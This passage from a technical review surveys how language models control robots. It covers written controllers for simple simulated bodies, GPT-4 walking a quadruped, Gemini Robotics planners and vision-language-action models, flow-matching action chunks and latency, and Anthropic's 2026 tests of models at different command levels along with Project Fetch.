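GPT-oss matched or beat the reinforcement-learning scores on four of the five tasks, but the comparison is loose. The reinforcement-learning scores come from other publications, and for most of these tasks Carvalho and Nolfi took the best of up to 50 controllers after testing each in only ten attempts, so a controller could have been chosen because it happened to get easy starting positions. They also argue that a language model should need less practice than reinforcement learning, which usually starts from random actions. This is plausible because some runs succeeded quickly, but they did not run reinforcement learning themselves to compare the number of attempts.

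They repeated Pendulum with a smaller GPT-oss model, leaving out parts of the prompt to find out which information mattered. Performance collapsed when the prompt contained no information about earlier attempts. It fell moderately when the prompt left out only the sensor readings or only the best strategy so far. Removing the previous strategy made no statistically significant difference. The model therefore seems to have learned a good deal from which rules earned which scores, and somewhat less from the sensor readings. Sensor records of intermediate length gave better results than very short or very long ones. A more exact description of which way a positive torque turns the bar improved the results substantially.

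### What the experiments leave open

Carvalho and Nolfi did not compare their controllers with a system that uses primitives, so their experiments show that a language model can solve these tasks without primitives, but not that primitives would have done worse. Most of the tasks could not have tested this, because balancing a pole is one continuous activity with no sequence of sub-behaviours to join.

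The experiments used no real robot, and none of the tasks involved grasping, pushing or inserting anything. The controllers received between two and six exact numbers at each step and returned one, whereas a robot arm has six or seven joints and often has to work from camera images. Carvalho and Nolfi acknowledge that success on these tasks doesn't establish how far the method extends to contact-rich tasks or humanoid robots. They expect longer records and larger bodies to strain the limit on how much text a model can take in. But the models they used are weak by the standards of late 2026, so their scores probably understate what the method can do now.

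A controller written in advance is fast because it runs without the language model, but this means the model cannot help during an attempt. The same is true of many motor primitives. Another program could call the finished Python function by name, which would make it a motor primitive written by a language model. Carvalho and Nolfi's real objection is to designing the parts without regard to the whole.

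The more recent *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tackles some of the practical limits. The language model writes the structure of a controller, such as a rule that a racing car should steer towards the centre of the track. The exact strength of each response comes from one recorded demonstration per task. To revise the structure, the model writes small tests that run over the complete record of sensor data. It sees only the results, so the length of the record no longer matters. One test showed that the car steered back towards the centre in only 14.9% of the steps it spent off the track, and the model added a stronger correction for those steps.

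With GPT-5-mini, these revisions raised the average score in a car-racing simulation from 767 to 882, about the same as the human demonstrations. An ordinary neural network trained on the same demonstration scored 637. In the door-opening task, the first controller drifted upwards because it assumed a straight movement. After three revisions, it reached for the handle and pulled, and the remaining distance between handle and target had fallen by about 80%. Opening a door involves contact and a transition from reaching to pulling, so it tests Carvalho and Nolfi's idea more closely than balancing a pole on a cart does. However, the task was still simulated, and it relied on a demonstration from a motion planner, which Carvalho and Nolfi's method avoids.

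### GPT-4 inside the control loop

Before Carvalho and Nolfi's work, *Prompt a Robot to Walk with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to control a simulated A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, while it walked. GPT-4 received 33 sensor values and returned a target angle for each joint, and an ordinary joint controller then moved the legs towards those angles.

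GPT-4 made ten decisions per second of simulated time, and the joint controller ran at 200 Hz. Carvalho and Nolfi mistakenly give 200 Hz as the rate for GPT-4. The simulator had to pause for each reply, as it did in the later walking experiment with GPT-6 Astra.

The prompt described the task, the order of the joints and the meaning of the numbers, followed by the sensor readings and actions from the last 50 time steps (five seconds). There was no history at the start, so Wang and colleagues used a recording from a controller already trained to walk by reinforcement learning. GPT-4's own actions gradually replaced the recording. The achievement is therefore smaller than it first appears, since GPT-4 was continuing from five seconds of successful walking. But it did more than copy the recording. It output noticeably different joint angles from the trained controller when given the same sensor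 readings, and it recovered when the robot nearly fell on rough ground.

Wang and colleagues tested variations of the prompt in five trials each, most lasting ten seconds. The robot had almost no chance of walking without the written description, and longer histories worked better than short ones. The robot could not walk when GPT-4 received only its past actions and no sensor readings. It also failed every 20-second trial when the prompt used ordinary decimals and negative numbers, but completed three of five when the researchers converted all the values to positive whole numbers, which GPT-4 processes as single units of text.

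Of the six language models they tried, only GPT-4 could produce a walk, and small changes to the prompt could ruin it. The gait was also worse than that of trained controllers running at 50 Hz or more. They could not raise GPT-4's rate without shortening the history, because 50 steps already took up nearly all the text the model could accept.

Carvalho and Nolfi use language models only between attempts, and the finished controller runs without them. In the other method, GPT-4 runs throughout the walk. It read about 7,300 units of text for every tenth of a second of walking, or about 730,000 for a ten-second trial, and the calls for the whole project cost about $2,000. GPT-4 could make a robot with 12 joints walk without anyone writing rules for it, though it needed an already trained controller to show it how to begin. That robot's body is far more complicated than anything in Carvalho and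 Nolfi's tests.

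## Gemini Robotics: a planner above a trained action model

GPT-4 could make a simulated robot walk only because the simulator paused for every reply. A real robot needs a faster controller. One way to build one is to train a network on recordings of robots at work, which Carvalho and Nolfi considered too laborious. Google DeepMind took this approach in its Gemini Robotics systems. A language model still plans, as in SayCan, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces the fixed list of skills and controls the robot's movements.

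### How the two models share the work

Google DeepMind describes the arrangement most fully in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). The upper model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"), is a version of Gemini trained further in spatial judgement, planning and estimating a task's progress. It calls the lower model, the VLA, as a tool. Unlike SayCan's skills, the VLA accepts any instruction in ordinary words.

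If someone asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London, the ER model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, decides which clothes to take, and sends the VLA an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA divides this into steps of a few seconds each, such as taking the jacket out of the wardrobe. Before it outputs motor commands, it can also generate short text describing the next movement, for example that the gripper should go left. The ER model monitors progress and sends the next instruction when it judges that the jacket is in the suitcase.

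The VLA can recover from some mistakes without help. In one trial, a humanoid was putting things into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The VLA's next note was to pick up the bottle with the left hand. SayCan would have continued as if the robot still held the bottle.

To find out how much the upper model contributes, the researchers tested eight long tasks on two kinds of two-armed robot. One task required the robot to memorise how a desk was arranged and restore it later. Another involved putting blocks in a drawer in nine steps. Partly finished tasks earned partial credit. The VLA alone scored 44% at best, while the two models together often came close to 80%. The researchers also replaced the ER model with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary model of the time, and tallied the reasons steps failed.

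| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER model as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better planning. The VLA also failed less often, although it was unchanged, perhaps because it received clearer instructions. With the better planner, bad plans caused as many failures as bad movements did. In SayCan's drawer trials, bad movements had caused all the failures.

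Deciding when a step is over is hard because a late answer describes a scene that has already changed. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the successor model identifies when a step ends with 91.3% accuracy and is off by 0.96 seconds on average. That error hardly matters when putting a jacket in a suitcase, but it would when pouring coffee, one of Google's examples. At 30 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds about two tablespoons.

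### From RT-2's numbers to chunks of movement

Google had tried a two-model design before. Lee (2026) recounts in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that in March 2023 Google's PaLM-E model produced commands such as "move the blue block to the left", and a smaller model on the robot turned them into movement. For RT-2, which came out that July and gave VLAs their name, Google removed the smaller model and trained the large one to control the robot directly.

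A language model outputs text, so *RT-2* (2023) represents movements as text. It divides the range of each dimension of movement into 256 equal bins, and the model outputs the bin numbers. Lee gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The first number encodes whether the robot should continue, the next three where the gripper should go, the next three how it should turn, and the last how far it should open. If one dimension spans 20 centimetres, each bin is about 0.8 millimetres wide, which is fine enough for most household tasks.

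RT-2 was slow. Its large versions ran in a data centre and sent one to three commands a second, so the arm moved a few inches, stopped for a new image and moved again, dozens of times in a task. But the robot could use what the model had learned from the internet. When asked to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it pushed the can towards her photograph, though none of the robot data had included her. The model learned its movements from more than 130,000 demonstrations in which people steered Google's robots, the data collection that Carvalho and Nolfi had in mind.

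Five roboticists left Google to found Physical Intelligence. The company's VLA π0.5, released in 2025, uses two techniques that have since become common. The first is the action chunk, a series of movements that the network produces together. The second is flow matching, which produces the chunk by turning random numbers into movements in a few steps. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion, the method behind many image generators. *Kairos* (2026) calls diffusion the dominant way of generating robot actions.

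To train the network, researchers take a chunk A from a demonstration and a chunk of random noise ε of the same size. They mix the two,

A_τ = (1 − τ) · ε + τ · A

where τ is between 0 (all noise) and 1 (all demonstration). The network receives the mixture, the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and has to predict the direction from noise to demonstration, A − ε. When the robot is working, there is no demonstration to aim for. The network starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions v, typically in ten steps:

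A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, τ, observations)

One number in the chunk, for example, is the angle of one joint at one moment. If the noise is −0.8 and the right angle is 1.2, the direction is 2.0, and ten steps of 0.2 lead from the noise to the right angle. The network does this for every joint and moment in the chunk at once.

The random start keeps the network from averaging different demonstrations. If a vase stands between the gripper and a cup, some demonstrators will have gone round it to the left and others to the right. A network that learned the average of these paths would steer the gripper into the vase. With flow matching, some random starts lead to the left-hand path and others to the right-hand one, and the steps in between keep the movement consistent.

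Flow matching is also much faster than generating numbers one after another. In *Language-Forcing* (2026), a network for a humanoid robot produces chunks of 48 actions with 35 numbers each, or 1,680 numbers in all. Using ten steps of flow matching, it goes from images to a finished chunk in an average of 91 milliseconds on a gaming graphics card.

### Moving while the next chunk is on its way

π0.5 produces chunks of 50 actions for a robot that takes 50 actions a second. Each action lasts 20 milliseconds, so a chunk covers one second. If the network needs 100 milliseconds to compute a chunk, it can prepare the next one while the robot is still carrying out the last. The table shows how this could work if the robot takes an image for a new chunk every half second.

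| Time | Network | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 s | Receives an image, starts chunk B | Carries out chunk A |
| 0.60 s | Finishes chunk B | Switches to B, starting with its 6th action |
| 1.00 s | Receives an image, starts chunk C | Carries out chunk B |
| 1.10 s | Finishes chunk C | Switches to C, starting with its 6th action |

The robot skips the first five actions of each chunk because the time for them passes while the software computes the chunk. *SENTINEL* (2025) describes this rule for a humanoid. The software divides the computing time by 0.02 seconds, rounds up and discards that many actions. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the first Gemini Robotics model kept its main network in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot, and took about 250 milliseconds from image to chunk. Under the same rule, it would discard the first 13 actions of each chunk.

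Both systems run at 50 Hz, meaning the joints get a new target 50 times a second, but the network gets a new image of the scene much less often. In the example, if a cup starts to slip just after the image at 0.50 seconds, the network won't get an image of it until 1.00 and the robot won't respond until 1.10. Even if the network starts computing a new chunk as soon as it finishes the last, the delay can reach 0.2 seconds. Between images, the joint controllers still correct the joints, but the movement is open-loop with respect to the cameras.

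Computing in advance also means that each new chunk starts from a place the hand has already left. A hand moving at 30 centimetres a second travels three centimetres in the 100 milliseconds that the network needs, and the robot may jerk when it switches chunks. VLASH, a method that Tang and colleagues published in late 2025, corrects for this. It uses the actions already scheduled for that interval to calculate where the hand will be when the new chunk begins, and gives the network that position instead of the current one. Compared with a robot that stops to wait for each chunk, VLASH made movements up to twice as fast and cut the reaction delay by a factor of up to 17, without losing accuracy. A robot using it could play table tennis with a person. The network still works from an old image, however, so VLASH can't correct for the movement of other objects, such as a cup someone has just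 nudged.

*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) addresses the problem of acting on an old image. A large model in the cloud sends its interpretation of the task, which may arrive late, and a small network on the robot combines it with the newest camera frame to produce the movements. During training, the researchers delay the large model's output by random amounts so that the small network learns to rely on the newest frame for anything that may have changed.

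### What remains of the argument against primitives

A VLA avoids most of the bad transitions that Carvalho and Nolfi expected between separately designed movements. It learned reaching, grasping and placing from demonstrations in which people did them together. It has no separate "grasp" routine that ends before a "lift" routine begins, and the hand need not stop between the two, because each chunk continues the movement in progress. It can also adapt a grasp to the object's position and try again if it misses.

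The ER model still issues instructions one at a time, so some joins between movements remain. Carvalho and Nolfi's concern about the upside-down glass applies if the ER model first issues the instruction "pick up the glass" and only later "fill it", because the first instruction doesn't indicate that the robot should start with its thumb pointing down. The VLA could choose the right grip if one instruction covered both steps, so how well the movements join depends partly on how the planner divides the task. SayCan had this problem at every step, but here it arises only between instructions, which may be half a minute of movement apart.

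The more important limit concerns where the skill comes from. The ER model can ask for anything, but the robot can do only what the VLA has learned from robot data, or something near it. A better language model on top would choose better steps and would not tie a better knot. In that respect a VLA resembles SayCan's picking network, only with far more skills and an interface made of sentences. (In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, language models could also overrule such a network's movements.)

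The separation between planner and VLA is only partial, because the VLA also starts out as a model trained on text and images. This is why RT-2 could find a picture of Taylor Swift, and it may be part of why newer models need less robot data. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Google's smallest VLA can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, usually with fewer than 200 examples. However, that model had already been trained on data from several other robots, which probably explains most of the reduction.

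Language models now also help produce the training data. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes how Google used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to develop Gemini Robotics 2.5, the VLA it released in November 2026. Argon builds a digital copy of a real scene from pictures and generates thousands of variations for practice. It also analyzes videos of failed attempts and suggests causes, which the developers test in simulation and on real robots. As with DrEureka, the language model contributes to low-level control before the robot moves.

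### What the robots can do

The results for Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, vary widely by task. The table combines figures from humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and a summary by the website gmagazine. The same model controlled all three sets of hardware.

| Hardware | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with simpler hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
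| | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Humanoid with five-fingered, 22-joint hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two arms with two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The two bulb tasks use the same hand and nearly the same twisting motion, yet the robot is more than twice as likely to succeed at unscrewing the bulb as at screwing it in. To screw a bulb in, the robot first has to line up the thread, which jams if the bulb tilts slightly. When the robot unscrews the bulb, the socket guides it. The low score for picking things up from the floor probably has more to do with balance, since a humanoid has to crouch and reach without falling over. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to become faster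 and more precise.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved on its predecessors by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, and moved 20% to 30% faster. These are relative gains, so a 100% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 80%. 智东西 lists several tasks that the earlier baseline model had hardly ever completed. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 5% to 100% for picking up pastries with tongs, and from 0% to 70% for untying a bow. It reached only 40% for folding trousers. Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan went from 0% to 52%, but Gemini Robotics 2 had scored 32% with a dustpan in July, so the tests must have differed and the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

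The result that drew the most attention was a 96% success rate in a trial with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz and the robot manufacturer Apptronik. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids worked on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Each robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them into the right containers, in the order the cars on the line needed them. The ER model kept track of the order, and the VLA moved the arms and hands. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the VLA needed only a few weeks of further training and that performance dropped very little when the robots moved to the real line.

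The companies called the trial a proof of concept, and according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the line speed. The meaning of the 96% figure also depends on what counts as one success. If it is the chance of placing a single bracket correctly and a car needs ten, the robot gets all ten right only about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), and someone has to check every container. If it is the chance of filling a whole container correctly, the result is much stronger. Either way, the task suits a VLA well because the brackets are rigid, come in known shapes and need little control of force, and a few weeks of training can concentrate on one job.

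VLAs are less dependable outside such conditions. Their performance fell steeply on rearranged LIBERO-PRO tasks, and general models such as GPT-6 Astra have begun to outscore them on some tests with real robot arms.

### Whether dexterity needs touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that developed the Roomba vacuum, thinks language is unrelated to the hard problems of robotics. In a 2025 essay on humanoid robots, he argued that dexterity depends on touch and that companies training robots from video are collecting the wrong data. He cites an experiment in which a person lights a match, then does it again with numbed fingertips. The second attempt takes about four times as long, although the person can see just as well.

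The first of these claims is too strong. Language training enabled RT-2 to identify what to push the can towards, and a better planner halved the failures of Gemini Robotics 1.5. But if Brooks means only that learning language does not teach a robot the hand movements for turning a screw, the Gemini results support him.

His claim about touch is harder to settle, because Benjie Holson, another roboticist, reports that systems using only vision have done tasks he had expected to need force sensing. In 2025 Holson published a list of household challenges for robots, including turning a key in a lock and washing a greasy pan, and within months Physical Intelligence had a VLA doing both.

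A robot can apply force without measuring it. Suppose an operator demonstrates wiping by commanding the gripper to move to a point two millimetres below the table top. The table stops the gripper, and if the arm gives way by one millimetre per newton, it presses with two newtons. A VLA trained on the operator's commands also learns to aim below the surface, and so presses on the table. It can also get some information about force from camera images, because sponges flatten and cloth stretches. Both approaches work as long as the arm and the objects behave roughly as they did in the demonstrations.

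Touch has an advantage when something changes suddenly and the cameras are slow to show it. Suppose a robot holds the wet half-kilogram bottle from the discussion of simulators with 6 newtons per finger when it needs 9.8. Friction supports only 3 newtons of the bottle's 4.9-newton weight, so it slides down, accelerating at 3.8 metres per second squared. If a VLA takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the bottle slips almost eight centimetres, which may be enough to lose it. A fingertip sensor connected to a fast controller could respond within a hundredth of a second, when the bottle has slipped a fifth of a millimetre.

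The Gemini results don't show whether Brooks or Holson is right. Parada describes the VLA in Gemini Robotics 2 as turning vision and language into motor control, and its 36% success rate with the light bulb is roughly what Brooks would predict. But with two-fingered grippers, the same model succeeded at 89.6% of precise insertions, which also depend on contact. The difference may be due more to the difficulty of coordinating 22 joints in each hand than to the lack of touch. To find out, someone would have to train the same model on the same hand with and without touch readings and compare the results on the light bulb task.

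## Anthropic's 2026 experiment: the same models at different command levels

SayCan, CaP-X and Gemini Robotics differ in both their language models and their kinds of command, so their results don't show how much depends on the command level. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, kept the models the same and varied the commands. It tested twelve language models from five companies on six robot bodies, nearly always in simulation. For each kind of control, every model received the same prompt. Most tests ran 35 times per model, and the main tests with an arm ran 200 times.

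### Six bodies and four kinds of control

| Body | Task | What the model sets under direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Keep it upright | Force or torque |
| One-legged hopper | Move forward | Joint torques |
| TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game | Keep a ball in the air | The flippers |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog with 12 joints | Balance, stand up, walk | Joint torques |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints | Balance, stand up | Joint torques |
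| Franka arm with 7 joints | Kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove | Movements of the hand |

Under direct control, the model chooses every command itself. With a written controller, it writes a Python function that turns sensor readings into commands, as in Carvalho and Nolfi's method. With a self-trained controller, it designs the reward, the network and the training schedule, then runs the reinforcement learning, whereas in Eureka the language model wrote only the reward. The model can also supervise a network that someone else has trained, by giving it instructions or correcting its movements.

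"Direct" control is less low-level for the arm than for the other bodies. The model outputs seven numbers for the movement of the hand and the gripper, which is gripper-position control, not joint control. A failure with the arm therefore doesn't show that the model can't control joints.

Berman and colleagues invented TwinFlipper so the tests would include a game no model had seen. The score is the time the ball spends above a set height without touching anything. Hitting the ball as hard as possible earns some points, but small, controlled bounces earn far more.

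### A simulator that waits for the model

For the first five bodies, the simulator paused while the model worked out its next command. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling the legged robots in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models made only 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, by which time the falling pole in the earlier example would be lying flat. The models would have to be 200 to 400 times faster to reach the estimated rate.

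A reply usually took 5 to 15 seconds when the input had one or two images, and typically 15 to 60 seconds when Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7 reasoned at length. These figures come from the logs of ordinary runs, and many replies took longer.

Pausing the simulator makes the tests easier than reality, but it also means that slowness can't explain any remaining failures. The arm didn't need the pause because its base is fixed and it holds its position between commands, so a slow model mostly takes longer.

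### Torques, code and training for legged robots

Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview (the strongest model in most of the tests) all wrote controllers that balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds. This was probably close to the full length of the test, because Berman and colleagues describe the test as long enough to show stable balance and short enough to repeat often. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote similarly good controllers but did far worse when they had to set the torques themselves. Opus 4.6 could keep the robot balanced by setting the torques directly but could not make it stand up.

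A robot dog stays on its feet if its joints hold their standing angles, so a controller for balancing can be very short. With invented constants, it might be:

```
for each joint:
    torque = 60 * (standing_angle - angle) - 2 * speed
```

This is the textbook joint controller with only its k_p and k_d terms. A computer can easily calculate it for 12 joints 83 times a second. Under direct control, the language model has to produce the torques itself, about 2,000 for two seconds of standing, and a few bad ones can tip the robot over. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 could write a good rule for balancing but could not apply it reliably step by step, even with unlimited time for each step.

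Even the controllers that the models wrote were fragile. Berman and colleagues reset the robot between attempts, and only a few models balanced it robustly on the first attempt. The stronger models were reasonably good at getting the Go2 up when it started on its belly. When the starting positions also included lying on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it up, which suggests that its solutions worked from only one posture.

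No model ever got the G1 humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. When the robot was already upright, later Claude models balanced it better than earlier ones, though still poorly. A humanoid is taller than a robot dog and has a smaller base, and to get up it has to shift its weight between several points of contact in the right order.

The models could also produce fast control by training a controller. For each legged robot, they had four hours and a graphics processor, and GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best controllers. On the three simple bodies, though, nearly every model did worse by training a controller than by writing one. Training involves many interdependent choices, and a bad reward may show up only after a long run. TwinFlipper was the exception. Only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent controller for this game, although it did relatively poorly with the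 other kinds of control. Trial and error may suit a bouncing ball better than rules written in advance, because a tiny error in one hit changes all the later ones.

On the simple bodies, the newer Claude models outperformed older ones mainly because they made better use of the results of earlier attempts. Their first attempts were about as good as those of older models, except for some strong ones by Mythos Preview at the pendulum.

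### The arm and the problem of where things are

The arm's 40 tasks came from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which LIBERO-PRO is based. After each movement, the model received images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but never the objects' coordinates. Under direct control, the models succeeded in 0 to 5.5% of trials. Mythos Preview had the highest score, with 11 successes in 200 trials.

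Many attempts got partway. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview, but it completed fewer tasks because it made more mistakes and needed more corrections. The arm waited safely for each command and software calculated the joint angles, so slow responses and difficulty controlling the joints can't explain most of these failures. The model still had to find the plate in an image and judge how far the hand was from it.

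To test whether this was the difficulty, Berman and colleagues added different kinds of information to the camera images for both the arm and a walking Go2. A network trained for walking kept the Go2 upright, and the language model only set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds.

| Robot | Aid | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Cursor that reports the object at a chosen point and its distance | Large improvement for every model |
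| Arm | Map of distances | Little or none |
| Arm | Labelled outlines of the objects | Little or none |
| Go2 | Compass heading in degrees | Improvement in every model and setting |
| Go2 | Distances shown as colours over the image | Little, and slightly harmful for stronger models |
| Go2 | Mark in the centre of the image | Little or none |
| Go2 | Camera behind and above the robot | Mythos Preview gained 10.7 points, Opus 4.7 gained 5.8, and Opus 4.6 lost 3.6 |

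The cursor is a small red X on the image from the gripper's camera. The model can move it to find out what lies under it and how far away that is. On a set of ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% (3 of 50 trials) to 32% (16 of 50). The map of distances also shows how far away things are, but the model has to read it as a picture, whereas the cursor supplies a number.

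The cursor made the arm no more skilful, so Mythos Preview must already have been able to guide the hand through many of the tasks it was failing, but lacked an accurate idea of where to send the hand. The cursor also makes the test easier than working in a real kitchen, where the robot would need a depth sensor and a program that recognises objects to get the same information. Better measurement solved only part of the problem, since Mythos Preview still failed about two thirds of the trials with the cursor.

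In another test, Gemini 3.1 described each scene in words, and the other models received the description instead of the image. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The advantage that Fu and colleagues found for written descriptions in CaP-X therefore seems limited to older models.

### Losing track of a walking robot

The Go2's walking network handled balance and footwork, but navigation was still hard. Berman and colleagues wrote eleven tasks and combined the results into one score from 0 to 100. Mythos Preview reached 54 at its best reasoning setting, and Opus 4.6 reached about 40. In one task, the robot had to get around invisible walls to reach a visible goal. Opus 4.6 scored 15% on it and the newer Opus 4.7 only 3%, even though Opus 4.7 was much better at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn.

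In another task, the model had no camera. It received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write all its commands in advance. Most models did badly at first but improved with practice runs, and Mythos Preview did well after just one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded, even after twenty practice runs. The models had learned one sequence of commands but not how to plan such sequences in general.

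The compass helped because a robot with only a forward camera has to use changes in the image to estimate how far it has turned. If its estimate for one turn is off by 10 degrees and it then walks five metres, it ends up almost 90 centimetres to one side and plans the next movement from the wrong place.

Berman and colleagues saw similar mistakes on a real Go2. None of the models got it round a loop of office hallways with any of the aids. Some walked the robot past an opening without recognising it, and others turned it too far and sent it in the wrong direction. In a simpler test, the robot had to find an overturned table with a large blue X on it. Grok 4.1 Fast found the table's reflection in a glass door, and the robot charged at the door until someone stopped it.

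Opus 4.6 had similar trouble with the mark in the centre of its image, though in one hallway the mark helped it notice that the robot was facing too far right and correct its course. In another run, it concluded that a small bin was out of the way because the bin appeared to the left of the mark. Because the robot is wider than a line down the middle of the image, the bin was still directly in front of it. The robot caught a leg in the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

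### Supervising a network that already knows the task

For the arm, the trained network was a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct. It first estimates the depth of the scene, then sketches the hand's path as up to five points on the image, then outputs movements. Lee, Duan and colleagues (*MolmoAct*, 2025) trained it further on demonstrations of the LIBERO tasks and measured a success rate of 86.6%. In Anthropic's experiment, the language model could give MolmoAct instructions and then accept, change or replace each movement it proposed.

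Every language model did much better working with MolmoAct than controlling the arm directly, but every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Berman and colleagues found that older models lost most of MolmoAct's performance, while the best newer ones preserved most of it. Mythos Preview had been the best at moving the arm directly, but it did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 here because it overrode MolmoAct too often.

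A rough calculation shows that a language model can do more harm than good by overriding MolmoAct, even if it spots every failure in advance and rarely raises a false alarm. Suppose MolmoAct alone would succeed in 866 of 1,000 attempts, as in Lee and colleagues' test, and the language model succeeds in 5.5% of the attempts it takes over, as Mythos Preview did by itself. If the language model takes over all 134 attempts that would have failed, it rescues about seven. If it also takes over one in every 100 of the attempts that would have succeeded, it loses about eight.

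Most real overrides are milder than this, because the language model can change one movement and then let MolmoAct continue. If half of the attempts with an override succeeded, the language model could interfere with about 15% of the attempts that would have succeeded anyway before it caused more failures than it prevented. That limit is still hard to meet for a model that often misjudges where the robot's hand is.

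The way MolmoAct moves may make overrides more harmful. In Lee and colleagues' LIBERO test, it produced eight movements at a time, each a change from the hand's current position, and the arm carried out all eight before the network received new images. If a supervisor shifts the third movement a centimetre to the left, the remaining five also happen a centimetre too far left. Anthropic's setup may have handled this differently, but an override can still leave the hand in a position that was not in the network's training data. Lee and colleagues had removed failed demonstrations from that data, so MolmoAct had fewer examples of recovering from a bad position.

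Besides changing individual movements, it is possible to guide such a network by drawing a path for the hand. Lee and colleagues let people draw one on the camera image for MolmoAct to follow, and found this more reliable than giving it instructions in words. A language model that drew the path could choose where the hand went and leave the details to the network.

### When the network is wrong

A supervisor is more useful when the trained network is likely to fail. Berman and colleagues made three new tasks in scenes from LIBERO, and MolmoAct completed none of them without a supervisor. Other VLAs have the same weakness, as the LIBERO-PRO results showed. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* that π0.5 tends to carry out the task it learned for a scene even when instructed to do a different one.

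MolmoAct alone scored zero on the new tasks. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did better when paired with it, but only Mythos Preview completed a substantial share of the tasks. These gains are less certain than the results on familiar tasks because each model had only 36 trials, and a single success was enough to beat MolmoAct alone.

Berman and colleagues counted a movement as accepted if the language model passed on all seven numbers unchanged. The number of accepted movements was informative only as a comparison between the two sets of tasks. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 accepted more movements than any other model on the tasks familiar to MolmoAct, but far fewer on the new tasks, so these two models could detect to some extent when MolmoAct was going wrong. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted movements at about the same rate on both sets.

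Berman and colleagues conclude that safety-testing a language model by itself can greatly understate what the model could do with a robot, because a deployed robot would probably come with a trained controller. Their arm results support this, since even the older models completed a good share of the tasks once they had MolmoAct.

### Project Fetch: writing the robot's software

A robot also needs software that connects to its sensors, finds objects and sends commands, and language models are much better at writing this software than at steering. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight employees with little robotics experience tried to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. They were split into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. That team took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed. Neither team got its robot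 to bring the ball back autonomously.

In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 do the programming alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the commands. On the four programming tasks that allow a comparison with both teams, the team without Claude had needed 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three runs and wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

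Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but without enough control to bring it back. People using the handheld controller could fetch the ball after some practice, because they watched where it rolled and adjusted the next nudge. A researcher with more experience of robotics also wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot and its software were capable of the task.

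Ilie and colleagues point out that none of the tasks required low-level control. The robot could already walk, and Opus 4.7 only had to direct it, so the model's speed at programming is not evidence that it could write a good walking controller. That evidence has to come from the tests with the simulated Go2, where models wrote controllers that set joint torques. In both experiments, though, the models did better at writing software than at tasks that depended on reacting well to each new situation.

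### Newer models and longer reasoning

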